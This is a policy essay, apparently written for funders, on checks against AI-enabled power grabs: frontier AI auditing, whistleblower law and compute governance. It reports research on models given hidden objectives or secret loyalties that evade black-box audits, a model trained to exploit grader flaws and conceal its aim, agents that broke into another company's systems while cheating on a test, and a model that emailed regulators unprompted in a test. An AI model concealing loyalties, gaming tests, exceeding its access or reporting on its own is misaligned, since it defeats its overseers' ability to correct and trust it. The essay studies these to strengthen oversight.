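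The approach is hard to apply to obedience research, which reduces one risk and increases another. For single projects, it roughly means moving money from techniques that give controllers fine command over a system to techniques that protect against AI takeover with less help to usurpers. Sandbrink and colleagues acknowledge that this requires some ability to foresee each technique's effects, which they think is sometimes possible. But there is still little evidence about which alignment techniques help usurpers most.

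The approach also supports pairing the research with checks if institutions count as technology. In a post announcing their paper, Sandbrink and colleagues see merit in a broad definition of technology that includes methods and institutional design as well as gadgets. Under that definition, checks on controllers would be risk-reducing technologies, and a funder would want them to arrive before the systems that plotters could use.

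How much to spend on checks depends on what would happen without the funder's money. One forum commenter divides progress into three parts: making AI more capable, aligning a single system with a single user, and aligning all systems, taken together, with society. If companies will solve the second part anyway, the third should get more of the money. If the second is much harder than the third, or the third can't advance without it, obedience research should come first. On this view, commercial demand for obedient AI is a reason to put the next grant into checks, but mainly for a funder whose research grants would otherwise pay for work companies are already willing to do.

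## Independent auditing bodies

An auditor can help stop an AI-enabled seizure of power only by finding evidence of it and passing that evidence to somebody who can act. AI companies already let outsiders test their models, mostly for dangerous abilities and for signs that a model has aims of its own. Such tests don't establish whether the people in charge could turn the model against everyone else, and those people control most of the relevant evidence.

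*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest plan for auditing these companies. It defines an audit as independent verification of a developer's safety and security claims, combined with an evaluation of the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor must have access to non-public information. The plan covers developers whose general-purpose systems are at most a year behind the best, and it concentrates on those that keep their models' weights private. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has a copy of them can run the model.

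### From contract to correction

The developer normally commissions the audit, chooses the evaluator and negotiates the contract in confidence, so outsiders rarely know what the evaluator agreed to leave out. Some developers don't name the evaluators they use. Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms, partly to stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor.

The contract also settles what the auditor may see. At the end of 2025, most evaluators had only black-box access, which means they could send prompts to a model and read its answers, as any customer can. White-box access also lets them inspect the model's weights and internal activity. To judge the company as well as the model, an auditor also needs interviews with staff, records of who approved which decisions, and an account of how the company used its computers, because unexplained computing time may point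 to an undisclosed training run.

The auditor then runs its own tests, tries to get past the safeguards, and repeats some of the company's tests to check the results. It also compares the company's written rules with what staff actually did. Brundage and colleagues warn against judging a whole company by one part of it. A company has many versions of its models, and an internal version may have wider permissions than the public product. An executive planning a coup would probably use an internal version, so an accurate audit of the public product could miss the danger.

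Before publication, the company can correct factual errors in the report and fix problems. The public then gets a summary or a redacted report, while the full one goes to the board and the executives, and sometimes to a regulator. The auditor cannot order anyone to act. Customers, insurers and governments can make a good audit a condition of doing business, but otherwise the company's leaders decide how to respond. That may be enough when the leaders want to know about faults, but if one of them is the plotter, the full report gives him advance warning.

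An audit's blocking rate is therefore lower than its detection rate. Suppose an auditor discovers half of all plots and is free to report four in five of those, and someone with enough power acts on half of the reports. These invented figures give a blocking rate of 20%, which is barely enough to justify moving half of the research budget in the earlier model.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) according to how much the auditor must take on trust. They describe their cost estimates as highly uncertain.

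| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can find | What the auditor can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; prompts to several versions of a model, a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that appear in standard tests; glaring gaps in documentation | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months; partial access to model internals, samples of training logs, staff interviews | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice; cherry-picked test results | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
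| AAL-3 | Several years; full access to models, authority to examine any decision | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion among several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; hardware checks, several independent teams, unannounced inspections | Small hidden training runs; secret systems without safeguards | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

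At AAL-1, auditors largely believe what the company tells them. At AAL-2, they collect their own evidence but still assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. A chief executive who had ordered a secret loyalty would be deceiving them, so a funder who worries about coups needs AAL-3 or AAL-4. Neither was feasible when the paper appeared in January 2026. Brundage and colleagues thought that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon. For now, they recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 for the leading developers.

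AAL-2 could still catch some plots. A plotter inside a company may be hiding his plan from honest colleagues, who would answer an auditor's questions truthfully and hand over logs he hadn't thought to alter. Auditors at this level also check that the model they examined is the one the company has deployed, which would stop a plotter from simply showing them a clean copy.

AAL-3 also requires that someone other than the audited company fund the audit and that an oversight body receive the unredacted reports. A plotting executive could then no longer hide a finding just by being the most senior person to see it.

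### Who commands the system

Safety and security auditors check whether a system behaves as its developer intends, and whether anyone can steal it or use it for harm. In an audit of command, they would determine who can give the system orders that override everyone else's, and who could stop that person.

Brundage and colleagues designed their audits around safety and security. They list four kinds of risk: intentional misuse, unintended behaviour, failures of information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. A seizure of power by a developer's own leaders could count as misuse, but their examples are crimes such as fraud, cyberattacks and weapons development. A secret loyalty planted in a model by a rogue employee would count as sabotage, which they place under information security, but if the chief executive ordered it, the security team might record it as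 an authorised change.

Auditors examining who controls a model might check whether one person acting alone can approve a training run or rewrite the model's standing instructions. They could also check who uses versions of the model that lack the usual refusals, and whether the people who make changes can delete the records of them. An AAL-3 auditor would have enough access to check all of this, but nothing in the list of risks calls for it.

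The current schemes call for audits of safety and security, but none specifically covers who commands the AI. Some evaluators define their work so that this question is excluded. For example, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concerns scheming, in which AI models covertly subvert their developers. That definition leaves out a model that is secretly loyal to the head of the company, because the model isn't subverting him.

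Under the same principles, audits could also cover who commands an AI. Apollo Research wants evaluators to verify or falsify developers' safety claims, and Brundage and colleagues also make verifying claims a central part of an audit. If a company publicly claimed that no single person could change what its models are loyal to, an auditor would have a specific claim to test. Funders could press companies to make such claims without waiting for a new law.

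### Testing for hidden loyalties

To test whether auditors can find a model's hidden aim, researchers have built models that have one. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to get high scores from the automated graders used in training, even where the graders were wrong. They gave it invented documents about the graders' biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of those biases. The model then exploited others that it had seen only in the documents. The researchers also trained it not to reveal its aim.

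Four teams who didn't know the objective then had three days to investigate the model. The three that had its weights and training data found the objective. The fourth could only send prompts, and failed. The successful teams searched the training data, provoked revealing behaviour from the model, and used sparse autoencoders, a technique that breaks a model's internal activity into features people can label.

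The result supports deep access, but it comes from four teams and one model. The teams also knew to look for concerning behaviour, and they had plenty of clues because the objective affected answers on many subjects.

A secret loyalty could leave far fewer clues, because a plotter needs it only at the decisive moment. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes a test of this harder case on models trained to favour a particular principal, the party they secretly serve. The auditing methods included fixed sets of prompts and Petri, a tool in which one AI model questions another and a third judges the conversation. The auditor received more information about the loyalty at each stage. In the tests with fixed methods, each combination of model, method and stage produced 30 answers, and people checked every answer that the automated judge flagged.

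The auditor detected the loyalty only after learning who the principal was, and even then detection rose only modestly. There were too few answers to tell which model was easiest to catch. No detections in 30 answers is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%, so a score of zero doesn't mean that detection is impossible. In another part of the experiment, the auditor knew both the principal and the loyalty's trigger. Petri's scores still didn't reliably separate the loyal version of one small model from the clean version, although people who read the conversations could see the difference.

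In practice, an auditor could guess the principal, since few people are in a position to order a secret loyalty. The chief executive and the head of state would be obvious guesses. But the results suggest that an auditor with only black-box access would probably miss the loyalty even after guessing correctly.

Auditors may do better to examine the training process than the finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late for some dangers, because the company may already have been using the model internally. Such tests also reveal little about the controls around the model, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, Apollo wants evaluators to see intermediate versions of a model, then the training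 data, and finally the record of how developers responded to warning signs.

Apollo has some evidence that intermediate versions of a model behave differently. It took versions saved during a training run of OpenAI's o3 and trained them further on invented documents. In one scenario about breaking a promise, a late version sided with the grader against the developer's preferences 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier version.

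Apollo was looking for models that scheme for their own ends, but the same records could expose a person who builds a secret loyalty into a model. That person would usually do so through training examples or rewards, and an auditor who can read those may find the loyalty. To avoid detection, the person would have to falsify the records as well as hide the model's behaviour.

All of these tools come out of alignment research. Researchers developed sparse autoencoders to understand what happens inside models, and the experiment by Marks and colleagues was also alignment research. Part of the research budget therefore pays for tools that auditors need, and a funder who discounted every alignment grant equally would cut funding for those tools too. Grants for detecting hidden aims deserve a smaller discount, or none, because they help against both dangers.

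But a plotter could also run every published test on his own model and keep training until it passed, so auditors need some tests that the developer has never seen. Such tests are hard to keep secret, because an evaluator who tests a model through the developer's own service has to send the developer the questions.

In an August 2026 pilot described by MINT Research, an evaluator tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner cannot read. This kept the test questions secret from Google and the model's weights secret from the evaluator. According to the pilot's technical report, the added computing overhead was below 5%, and legal agreements and code review took most of the effort.

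The pilot covered a small, cheap model and standard prompts about harmful content. The evaluator couldn't inspect all of Google's code, and Google's own services verified that the enclave was genuine. This setup helps keep an honest company from accidentally training on the questions, but it offers less protection against a plotter who controls the verification.

### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

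Even an auditor with excellent tools may hesitate to upset the client who pays. The best evidence on this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where many industrial plants had to have environmental audits by auditors they chose and paid themselves. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial of a different system, conducted with the state's pollution regulator.

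About half of the 473 plants in the trial moved to the new system. These plants no longer chose their auditors, who were randomly assigned and paid a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians repeated a random sample of the measurements (back-checking). In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (dust and soot), while back-checks put the true figure at 59%. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. Plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount compared with the differences between plants, and the heaviest polluters made the largest cuts.

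The trial shows that auditors respond to how they are hired and paid, and that companies respond to honest audits. It cannot show how much each change contributed, because the treated plants received all the changes together.

### From hundreds of plants to a few AI companies

Central payment would be the easiest part to copy. Companies or a foundation could pay into a common fund, so the auditor's fee wouldn't depend on any one client. This matters more in AI than in Gujarat because there are so few clients. Rules in other fields often treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. An auditor whose only clients were six AI companies paying equal fees would get about 17% of its fees from each.

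Assigning auditors at random would help less. If only four auditors were good enough, a company would get the same one again a quarter of the time, and conflicts of interest might reduce the choice further. Frequent changes would also lose knowledge, since an AAL-3 audit takes years and depends on understanding the company well. A sensible compromise might be to assign a lead auditor for several years and, each year, give a smaller part of the work to a different team.

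Back-checks are harder still. In Gujarat, a second technician could measure the same pollutant at the same chimney. A second AI auditor could similarly repeat a test of whether a model can write working attack code, but two auditors who found no secret loyalty might both have missed it. A central body could instead test the auditors by giving them a model with a known hidden objective, as Marks and colleagues did, and publishing how often each auditor found it. This would measure the auditors' skill, although a hidden objective planted for a test may be easier to find than one planted by a serious plotter.

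Gujarat also had a regulator that received the reports and could penalise the plants. Without one, honest reports might have changed much less. Factory owners mostly wanted to avoid the cost of cleaning up, so a credible threat of punishment could persuade them to clean up. Someone close to controlling a country has more to gain and may expect to control the regulator too. The trial is therefore good evidence about how to get honest reports, but weaker evidence about whether those reports would stop a coup.

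Somebody also has to run the fund and assign the auditors, and a head of state planning to seize power would want an ally in that job. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public oversight, partly because this keeps any single institution from controlling the scrutiny of AI. They propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the nonprofit that the United States created after the Enron scandal. The new body could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

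The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), the nonprofit behind much of this plan, refuses money from frontier AI companies and their executives but accepts free use of their models, according to MINT Research. It carried out the Gemini pilot without payment. Its director, Miles Brundage, has suggested pooled industry funding for audits, or a rule that lets companies pay for an auditor but not choose one.

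By its launch in January 2026, AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it sought to cover 14 staff for two years (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). Its donors include Halcyon Futures, Fathom, Coefficient Giving, the Good Forever Foundation, Sympatico Ventures and the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer that would benefit if audits became common. Geoff Ralston, Craig Falls, and current and former non-executive employees of frontier companies also gave money. No donor supplies a majority of the funding, according to Brundage in *The Launch of AVERI*.

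The full budget comes to about $6.5 million a year. At the rough prices above, the same amount would pay for an AAL-2 audit of each of six companies. But AVERI runs pilots, drafts standards, builds tools and argues for laws, and it does not plan to become a regular auditor. A grant to AVERI would do little to stop a plot this year, though it could make later audits much better.

### What companies have to do

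Illinois has gone furthest towards making audits compulsory. SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission an independent audit of their compliance every year from January 2028 and publish a summary. But developers still commission their own auditors, as the plants did under Gujarat's old system.

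Two California bills introduced in 2025 took different approaches to AI auditing, and neither became law that year. SB 813, as introduced, would let the state's attorney general license private bodies to certify AI models, and developers of certified models would gain a defence against some lawsuits. This would give companies a reason to seek an audit, but if they can choose among certifiers, the lenient ones will attract business. AB 1405 would make AI auditors register with the state and let people report misconduct by them. A register could help exclude bad auditors, but it wouldn't require developers to hire good ones.

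President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the accord is voluntary. Each company promises internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The accord does not set up a common government-appointed auditor or prescribe a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

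Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether a company's controls work as the company intends. The document mentions cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and models that hack other systems. The board committee is the most useful part for restraining a chief executive, provided he hasn't chosen its members.

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI made a stronger promise to let outsiders work inside their companies as embedded evaluators, with much the same access as employees. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for this work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies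 they assess.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is a more independent choice. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess.

Companies and evaluators have found it harder to agree on what evaluators may publish. In early October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control, according to two people who spoke to Reuters for *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this didn't describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before could reach their own conclusions and decide what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it sought only to remove confidential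 information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Redactions could be a serious problem for an audit of command, because a list of who can change a model, and how, is the sort of information companies call confidential.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements do not give them the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Nobody outside the company can make OpenAI keep that promise.

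METR had already worked inside OpenAI, but only after an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Three investigators then spent six days at OpenAI and used about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct messages between the agents. MINT Research reports that OpenAI and the investigators had agreed in advance not to examine how the behaviour arose in training. Evidence of a planted loyalty would most likely be found in the training process, and an investigation that began after a coup would be too late.

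Embedded evaluators might find such evidence earlier, but they need employees who are willing to talk to them. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they had lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. One of the two said former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

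## Whistleblower protections

Employees of an AI company see its work every day, while auditors examine it at set times and rely largely on records the company provides. Some employees would probably notice preparations to misuse its AI. Whistleblower laws encourage them to report wrongdoing or danger, mostly by forbidding employers to punish them for doing so.

### How a disclosure can fail

Suppose an engineer at an AI company finds training examples that teach a new model to put the chief executive's orders above the company's written rules. She can't tell whether they are part of a plot, a clumsy test, or another team's research on secret loyalties.

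An engineer's contract may be the first obstacle to whistleblowing. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and so risked losing nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). An engineer who wants to stay anonymous can't rely on press coverage in the same way.

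A whistleblower may also find that nothing she saw was illegal. In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter that criticised broad confidentiality agreements and noted that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. For example, training a model to favour the chief executive may be legal, even though plotting to overthrow a government is a crime.

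If the company then dismisses her, she may struggle to prove why. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that hardly anyone could prove retaliation in such a case, and that the remaining staff will notice.

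Finally, the recipient of her report has to be able to act on it. If she goes to California's attorney general, someone there must understand what the training examples do and obtain the files before anyone deletes them. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds that the attorney general has no clear mandate to step in when nobody has broken a law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks.

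### What California's law covers

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. It places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The law protects whistleblowers who make either of two kinds of report.

Any employee can report a violation of the law, including SB 53. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and make no materially false statements about those risks. An employee who reasonably believes that the company has broken these rules can safely tell the authorities.

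Reports of dangers that break no law are protected only if they come from a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The Institute for Law & AI thinks this definition could include everyone who works on information security, or only a few members of a safety team. An engineer who works on training couldn't be sure it included her.

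The danger must also be catastrophic, meaning that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The AI model must contribute by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by escaping its developer's or user's control, or by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

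This definition leaves out most of what a usurper would do. A model that hacks an army's systems on its own could qualify, but the same attack ordered by a chief executive would not, however many people it harmed. The law also excludes lawful activity by the federal government. A lawyer might argue that a model secretly loyal to one executive has escaped the control of the company that developed it, but an employee who relied on that argument would be taking a large risk.

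Companies could close part of this gap themselves. If a large developer promised in its published framework that no single person could change whom its models obey, breaking that promise would violate SB 53, and any employee could report it. Funders who press companies to make such promises would help whistleblowers as well as auditors.

SB 53 does not protect contractors, although AI companies often use them to test models for dangerous behaviour. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists the removal of contractors among the changes to the bill. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed who was eligible for protection.

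The law bars developers from using contracts, including secrecy agreements, to stop covered employees from making protected reports. Employers must also tell staff about their rights in writing every year, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025).

Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share reports with officers and directors every quarter. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* explains that an officer accused in a report does not receive it. That would help the engineer, provided no other officer warned the chief executive.

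The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in in under 11 minutes. A lawsuit is a stronger deterrent because the employee can seek damages and a court order, and SB 53 shifts much of the burden of proof to the employer.

### The federal bill and the European channel

Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill several of these gaps. He introduced the bill, U.S. Congress' *S. 1792* (2025), in May 2025 with five other senators from both parties as sponsors. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. It sets no minimum number of deaths. A chief executive's preparations to use AI against the government would fit the bill's wording much better than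 California's.

A worker who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor and then go to federal court for reinstatement, double back pay and compensation. Whistleblower Network News' *Congress Introduces Urgently Needed AI Whistleblower Bill* adds that an employment contract could not waive these rights. But the bill doesn't give the government new powers to stop the danger a worker reports.

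The bill had not become law by 5 November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, but the bill has had support from both parties.

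A broader federal law could also weaken existing protections. Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* reported that a draft by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte combined whistleblower protections with a three-year block on state laws governing model development. Trahan has since been reworking a bill she wrote with Obernolte so that it would override only weaker state laws, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

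The European Union's 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects more kinds of people. It covers contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees, along with relatives who could suffer retaliation at work. Since August 2026, it has applied to reports of breaches of the EU's AI Act. It can also protect someone who goes to the press, for example if the authorities fail to act in time or the public faces imminent danger.

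The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models, opened an encrypted channel for anonymous reports in November 2025. Unlike California's attorney general, it specialises in AI, and it can demand information from developers. But the AI Act doesn't cover AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, including some of the systems that matter most in a coup. An engineer employed in San Francisco could send the office a report, but European law might do little to protect her if her employer fired her.

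### What happened after people spoke out

The best-known AI whistleblowers have gone public, often after leaving their jobs. Kokotajlo's refusal and the press coverage led OpenAI to back down over his equity, but gave no one the power to investigate the dangers he feared.

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, partly because, he said, AI developers sincerely think the technology might wipe out humanity before 2030. Alarm about AI grew after his announcement, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Senators were soon discussing a bill that would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions, and send government auditors to test their products. President Trump suggested that he wouldn't sign new rules.

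Coxon warned about the direction of the whole industry, and within days leaders of large AI companies called for slower development, so his own influence is hard to measure. Public warnings like his can change what politicians discuss, but stopping a particular plot takes specific evidence. That evidence usually has to come from someone who still has access and therefore has more to lose.

### What makes people come forward

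The best evidence on whistleblowing comes from corporate fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees brought 17% of the cases to light, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission. But in 82% of the cases where the employee who spoke up was named, that person was fired, quit under pressure or had to accept significantly different duties.

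Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to expose fraud. In health care, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care fraud often involves government money, and the False Claims Act gives people who expose fraud against the government a share of what it recovers. Health care differs from other industries in other ways too, so rewards may not explain the whole gap. The study also doesn't cover frauds that stayed hidden.

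Congress created a reward programme at the SEC in 2010. If a tip leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the whistleblower can receive between 10% and 30% of the money collected. According to the SEC's annual report for 2024, the programme had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people since it began. In 2024, 47 people shared about $255 million.

In the same year, about 25,000 tips came in, and two people sent more than 14,000 of them. An AI regulator that offered rewards would therefore need enough skilled staff to find the few useful reports.

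Rewards are harder to arrange for AI whistleblowers. The SEC's awards depend on the penalties it collects, but a warning that prevents a coup may lead to no penalty. Grassley's bill offers no rewards. Staff at leading AI companies may also hold equity worth millions, so a modest reward wouldn't cover their losses. A donor could pay a fixed sum instead, but the accused company would say that the witness had been paid to talk.

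### What a donor can buy

Legal advice is probably the best place to start, because an employee can lose protection by taking the wrong document or telling the wrong person. A lawyer can explain these limits before the employee acts. If the company retaliates, a defence fund can pay for the employee's lawsuit. Under SB 53, that lawsuit may cost the company far more than the fine.

Income support would help a whistleblower who can't find another job in a small industry. A donor couldn't replace millions of dollars in equity for many people, but it could promise a year or two of salary to those who suffer retaliation after making a careful report to a proper authority. An independent panel could decide who qualifies, without considering whether the accusation helped the donor's cause.

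Employees may also need technical advice before they are sure that there is anything to report. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit formerly called OAISIS, runs a service called Third Opinion that lets insiders at AI companies ask independent experts questions without sharing confidential material. They send the questions anonymously through Tor, a network that hides where a message comes from. The engineer could ask whether training examples like the ones she found have an innocent explanation.

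A detailed question to this service could reveal who asked it, and an expert who sees no documents can only answer in general terms. The initiative also campaigns for AI companies to publish their internal whistleblowing policies. Its founder, Karl Koch, co-wrote the article by Sayidali and colleagues, so the article's argument for stronger protection comes partly from an advocate in the field.

The agencies that receive reports also need help. The Institute for Law & AI says that California's attorney general and Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports, need specialists to assess AI risks. Donors could pay for training or, where the law allows, temporary placements for engineers. They would have to choose people without ties to the companies under investigation. This would make every later report more useful, whereas a defence fund mainly helps the people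 who use it.

### When few people are left to notice

The main objection to relying on whistleblower protections is that they become less effective as AI improves. Coups once needed many people, any of whom could refuse to take part or reveal the plan. Obedient AI can replace these people, and laws that protect employees do little once AI does all the sensitive work.

A simple calculation with invented figures shows how quickly the protection could fade. Suppose each person who knows about a plot has the same independent chance of reporting it, and better protection raises this chance from 5% to 10%.

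| People who know | Chance of at least one report at 5% each | Chance of at least one report at 10% each |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 92% | 99% |
| 10 | 40% | 65% |
| 5 | 23% | 41% |
| 2 | 10% | 19% |

Better protection raises the chance that somebody talks by only 7 percentage points when 50 people know, because somebody probably would anyway. It raises that chance by 25 points when ten people know and by 9 when only two do. Protection is therefore most valuable when automation has removed most but not all of the witnesses.

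If one report in five stopped the plot, better protection would raise the blocking rate by about 5 percentage points with ten witnesses and 2 points with two. In the earlier model, a check that costs a tenth of the research budget must block about 3% of seizures to be worth funding. Better protection would meet that threshold with ten witnesses but not with two. Real witnesses also influence each other, so fear like that reported after OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026 could silence a large group all at once.

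One reply is to protect whistleblowers now, while many people still work on training AI systems. A secret loyalty that AI systems pass on to their successors has to begin in some generation, and if people still help to train that generation, one of them may notice it. This is a reason to fund these protections early, since the same grant will achieve less once companies have automated training.

Governments or companies could also require a minimum number of people to take part in sensitive work. For example, they might require ten employees from different teams to review any change to who a frontier model obeys. But a chief executive could choose ten loyal reviewers, or give the reviewers more material than they could read. Each extra person with access also increases the risk of theft or spying. The rule would work better if someone other than the chief executive chose some of the reviewers,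 and if all the reviewers had the same legal protection as covered employees.

The third reply is to let AI systems report wrongdoing themselves, as some have already done in tests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, describes a test in which the model was given access to email and told to act boldly on its values. When it found evidence of fraud in a fictional drug trial, it emailed regulators and a news organisation.

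Unauthorised whistleblowing by AI systems could do great harm. An AI system often sees only part of the situation, and even one false accusation in every million conversations would mean 1,000 in every billion. Someone could plant evidence to make the system accuse a rival. A misaligned system could use its freedom to report as cover for working against its operators. Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, tells the model to rule out unauthorised whistleblowing for now, partly because the model's judgement isn't yet good enough.

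Reporting by an AI system also conflicts with obedience. A system that reports its controller to a higher authority is less corrigible, and obedience research could help the controller train it not to do so.

A safer design would let the system refuse an order and report it only to people named in advance, such as a board committee and an outside evaluator. They would investigate, and the system would take no further action. The company would have openly approved this channel, so using it would not be disobedience. A plotter could still switch the channel off, but if the chief executive couldn't alter the record of that change, the evaluator would know that someone had done it.

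## Compute governance

Compute governance means regulating AI through the hardware it runs on, either by controlling who can use that hardware or by collecting information about how they use it. A plotter who replaces his staff with AI has fewer people who could betray him, but he needs many chips, because frontier AI runs on specialised processors in large data centres.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) gives four reasons why chips are easier to govern than data, algorithms or talent. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, usually in one place, so outsiders can find the building. A seller can refuse to hand over a chip, whereas anyone who has a trained model can copy it. Officials can count chips and work out how many operations they perform per second. Finally, very few companies make advanced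 AI chips. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces.

Better algorithms weaken this advantage because developers need fewer operations each year to reach a given level of ability. This is a serious problem for anyone trying to prevent all access to a fixed capability, such as help with designing a pathogen. It matters less for coups, since a usurper who wants an edge over everybody else will probably still need more chips than others have.

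Four kinds of measure could restrain the people who control AI, and they work differently against each of the three routes to a coup.

| Measure | AI openly loyal to a leader | Secret loyalty | Exclusive access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting large training runs | Reveals that a large model exists, but not whom it obeys | Reveals almost nothing | Reveals that one project is pulling ahead |
| Disclosing internal computer use | Reveals large government projects, unless they are secret | Reveals unexplained training jobs | Reveals how much AI labour the leaders keep for themselves |
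| Hardware that proves or limits use | Could stop unapproved models from running on equipped chips | Could protect training records from tampering | Could cap training or require several people's approval |
| Access for overseers and rivals | Helps officials examine a system before they rely on it | Helps outsiders find the loyalty, if they can see inside the model | Ends the monopoly directly |

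### Reporting large training runs

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing this threshold, or of learning that it will, and must assess and reduce the model's risks. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that training GPT-4 took about twice the threshold, so today's leading models should easily exceed it.

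California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. President Biden used the same figure in a 2023 executive order, which also required companies to tell the government the location and power of their largest chip clusters. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

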